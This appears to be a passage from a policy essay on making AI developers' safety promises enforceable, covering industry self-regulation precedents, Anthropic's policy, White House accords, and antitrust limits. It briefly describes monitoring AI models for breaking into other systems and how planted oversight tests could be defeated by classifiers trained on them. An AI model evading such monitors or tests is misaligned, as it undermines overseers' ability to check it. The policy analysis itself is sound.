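| **Order with a monitor** | The monitor can | Yes, if it limits business | Yes, while the regulator stays interested | Yes | With the regulator's consent |
| **SB 53** | Partly, from published reports | Probably not | Depends on the Attorney General | No | Yes |
| **Deception law** | Rarely, without inside evidence | Depends on how courts count violations | Depends on officials' priorities | No, unless the firm promised notice | Yes |
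| **EU oversight duties** | Regulators can, on inspection | Yes, on paper | Untested | Yes, for a single firm | Yes, within the required human role |

The refund firm can set up oversight similar to a regulator's, though it cannot order a regulator to watch it. Its board could appoint a review officer for a fixed term, with a budget the manager can't cut and a bonus tied to total losses from fraud and delay. Raising the threshold in the software would require the officer's key. The firm would publish its caseload limit and its promise of 90 days' notice. Its contract with the reviewers would repeat the limit and let them report a breach directly to the outside auditor.

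The manager would then need the officer's agreement, the reviewers' silence and a false public statement to loosen the rule quietly. The owners could still dismantle the whole arrangement openly after 90 days. To bind themselves too, they would have to give someone they cannot dismiss the power to approve changes, and accept that this person may sometimes be wrong.

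## Agreements among competitors

Even if the refund firm hands its review rule to someone it cannot dismiss, it can still lose customers to a rival that reviews nothing. An agreement that binds both firms would remove that competitive pressure. It will last only if the members measure review the same way, detect when one stops, and punish that firm without releasing the others from the agreement.

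Left to themselves, firms will choose the measure that makes them look best. One might count a classifier's check as a review, while another might report a catch rate only for the refunds its reviewers saw. A joint auditor could plant the same kinds of test at every member firm and apply the same pass mark.

Members need to choose the punishment carefully because honest firms will sometimes fail. Reviewers who catch 90% of bad refunds have about a 0.08% chance of catching fewer than 80 of 100 test cases. In a group of fifty such firms tested every quarter, one will fail through bad luck about every six years. If members respond to any failure by abandoning review, that one failure ends the agreement for all fifty. Fining the firm that failed keeps the others' promises in place. In the earlier payoff example, a firm that is lax while the others keep reviewing gains 2 a quarter, so a fine slightly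 above 2 removes that gain, provided the auditor always detects the lapse.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared a public backlash and stricter laws, and in 1989 their trade association launched the Responsible Care programme. Members had to adopt its principles and six codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. They reported their own progress, and the association had no explicit penalty for those who fell behind.

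*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compares members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using official records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Members tended to pollute more than other companies in the same line of business, and they improved more slowly after the programme began. Heavy polluters had the most to gain from the programme's good reputation, and nothing in its early design kept them out or forced them to improve.

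Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later reached a similar result. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than statistically similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study the same researchers found that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. A plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. The association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

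American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that year. About every two years, INPO inspects each plant for roughly two weeks, with a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. It grades the plant and keeps the grade from the public, but chief executives have seen one another's grades at an annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down, is a backstop to both INPO and the insurer.

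Peer pressure was not always enough. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting its managers to change. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left.

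American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Over about two decades, their output rose from under 60% of capacity to about 90%. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the commission also tightened its rules and many owners later had stronger financial reasons to keep plants running.

INPO had inspectors who saw the work themselves, an insurer that could charge for a bad grade, and a regulator that could close the plant. Responsible Care began with none of these. The utilities also had an easier problem. Most were local monopolies in the 1980s, so a careful one did not lose customers to a careless one. They also expected another serious accident anywhere to threaten every reactor in the country, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved.

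Regulators can also strengthen promises that companies make individually. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had committed to police their own compliance with air pollution law. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if the plants had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Close inspection of competitors may reassure a plant's managers that they are not the only ones paying to comply.

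### Anthropic's promises that depend on rivals

When Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, it kept three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is ahead** | It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
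| **Rivals are careful** | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it does |
| **A rival has a better safeguard** | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

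The promise for when Anthropic is ahead takes effect only with clear evidence about competitors, but ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. Since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the promise may seldom apply.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Suppose five rivals are close to such a model, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to show that its risks are contained. The chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If only four can, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies. Its remaining promise, to copy better safeguards, still applies, but Anthropic can decline a safeguard that would cost it more than it cost the rival.

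Anthropic also decides whether each situation has arisen. A member of its staff, the responsible scaling officer, is in charge of judgement calls about what the policy means. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its best judgement. Rivals keep unreleased models and security measures secret, and their published risk reports may leave out important details. A safe rival might be unable to prove that it is safe without exposing its defences.

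How often such a promise binds a firm therefore depends heavily on what it requires when nobody knows what the rival is doing. Suppose the refund firm's rival is strict in 90% of quarters, and an auditor can prove what the rival is doing only half the time. If the firm promises strict review only when it has proof that its rival is strict, the promise binds it in 45% of quarters. If it promises strict review unless it has proof that its rival is lax, the promise binds it in 95%, including the 5% in which the rival is lax but the auditor can't prove it. Anthropic's wording works like the first promise, so a lack of information releases the company.

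Anthropic's policy says the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers must make a case for their safety and whether that case is good enough. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this voluntarily in the meantime. An evaluator with access to several companies could tell each one whether the others were meeting a standard, without revealing their secrets.

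### The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

American developers have twice made joint promises at the White House. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments on topics such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them.

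The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17% there, or about 8 of 48 points, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Some companies had also promised to protect model weights although they mostly didn't develop models. The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anyone's behaviour, since the companies that scored best may already have been doing what they pledged. The researchers recommend that future commitments define what would count as fulfilment, suit the kind of company making them, and require a public report, for example six months later.

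On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a second set of promises, now usually called the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent auditor also assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

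The accord is close to a joint promise of oversight, and its layers resemble INPO's design more than early Responsible Care's. But it creates no new legal duties. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that no one announced a way to enforce it. It also sets no common standard. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the accord's statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Two auditors could therefore approve two companies by different standards, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones.

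Reactions differed over whether a voluntary accord was the right place to start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but noted that it left other questions open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

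The government has since added some pressure. In October its AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the six companies accepted dates. By December 31 each is to set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and should "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

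The auditors' independence will matter as much as the dates. Under Anthropic's policy, its outside reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue. If all six signatories adopted that rule and required auditors to publish their findings, they would find it harder to comply with the accord in form only.

### Calls for a slower pace

Seventeen days before the accord, the heads of four leading developers had endorsed a more ambitious proposal, that companies slow the pace of AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for it in an essay published on September 12, and within nine hours Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had publicly supported it, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

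The essay proposed giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, including offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did, and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. Such access could help companies get evidence about their rivals, because an evaluator inside the building can watch how people work instead of relying on a report. Amodei also hoped that the companies, with government help, would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

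He ranked possible agreements between countries by difficulty. The easiest was a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, was harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself was the hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles. Inspectors could count missiles, but there is no agreed unit for the speed of AI research, as Anthropic's repeated revisions of its own threshold suggest.

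Competitors outside an agreement also limit how much its members will give up. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over companies in authoritarian states, chiefly China. If American developers were eight months ahead, for example, they could agree to slow down by at most eight months.

Critics questioned the motives as well as the plan. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. An agreement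 that freezes everyone's position benefits the leader most, so the leader's support for it is weaker evidence of sacrifice than support from a company that is behind.

In November Amodei moved further from voluntary promises and proposed legislation. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, let the government block risky training, and put the speed limit into law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. Axios reported that Sacks called this plan regulatory capture too. The charge is hard to dismiss, since large companies can bear the cost of rules more easily than small ones. But a legal duty would at least bind Anthropic as well, while the company's own policy leaves it free to change its mind.

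Congress now has three bills that would back such promises with a regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft called the SAFE AI Act as the strictest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve. The regulator could also require developers to maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight. That requirement would be the closest thing so far to a review threshold that no developer could lower alone, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

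### What antitrust law allows

Rivals who agree to review more also agree to stop competing on something customers may value, such as faster refunds. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on such agreements, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some almost automatically, including agreements to fix prices, divide customers or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against the harm.

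An agreement between AI developers to pause together is legally risky because it looks like a restriction on output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines four versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

| How companies come to pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| **Each decides alone, under public pressure** | Little, because there is no agreement |
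| **They sign a contract with each other** | Considerable, because a court may condemn it without weighing its benefits |
| **Each signs with the same auditor, and all pause if one fails** | Some, though independent tests with fixed criteria would help their defence |
| **A law requires it** | None |

In June 2026 Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. Milder cooperation, such as sharing incident reports or testing each other's models, is much less likely to break the law. Companies may still avoid it, because an investigation is expensive and there is little official guidance. Federal agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before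 working on safety. That is probably right for most safety work but less clear for an agreed slowdown.

A promise by two retailers to review every refund above $200 wouldn't directly limit sales or prices, so a court would more likely apply the rule of reason. But safety would not be a complete defence. An engineers' society that forbade its members to bid against each other on price argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. The retailers would do better to argue that a common standard lets customers compare firms than that it prevents a price war.

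The firms' agreement would be safer if an independent body wrote the standard, published its reasons and opened the standard to every firm, including new ones. The standard should also be a minimum that members can exceed, and each member should set its own prices and decide alone how many refunds its agent handles. The auditor should tell competitors only whether a firm passed, and keep that firm's costs, customers and plans confidential. Agreeing on a $1 review fee or a joint cap of 1,000 refunds a day would expose the firms to the kind of antitrust case they want to avoid.

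Firms could also use existing legal protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge research ventures and bodies that develop standards by the rule of reason. For those that notify the government, the act also limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that are short, open to review and tied to a specific danger. Firms can also ask the Justice Department in advance how it would respond to their plan, though a favourable answer doesn't stop a private party from suing.

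### A trade body for firms that use agents

Online retailers probably couldn't create an equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). There are thousands of them, they compete for the same shoppers, and many bad refunds at one do little damage to the others. A retailer that reviewed its agents poorly would gain the most from displaying the association's badge, as the more polluting chemical companies did. Without backing from an insurer or regulator, the association would also hesitate to expel members whose fees it needed.

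An agreement among payroll firms has better prospects. Their clients want the agents reviewed, and one agent that sent a month's wages to the wrong accounts could make employers distrust every firm that uses agents. An insurer could require firms to join the agreement and charge them more after a failed test. Each insurer should decide this separately, since a joint refusal to cover non-members would raise its own antitrust problem. Government labour agencies already pursue employers who pay late, so they could demand the test results after a serious error.

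Such a body could also test more cheaply than its members could alone. If writing 400 realistic planted tests a year costs $200,000, fifty firms sharing the cost would pay $4,000 each. But reviewers who move between firms might recognise the tests, or a vendor might train its classifier on them, so the body would have to keep replacing them and hold some back.

Even before an insurer or regulator backed it, a trade body could define a catch rate and publish a standard way to measure it. A payroll client, bank or insurer could then write that definition into its own contract and enforce it without the cooperation of the rest of the industry.
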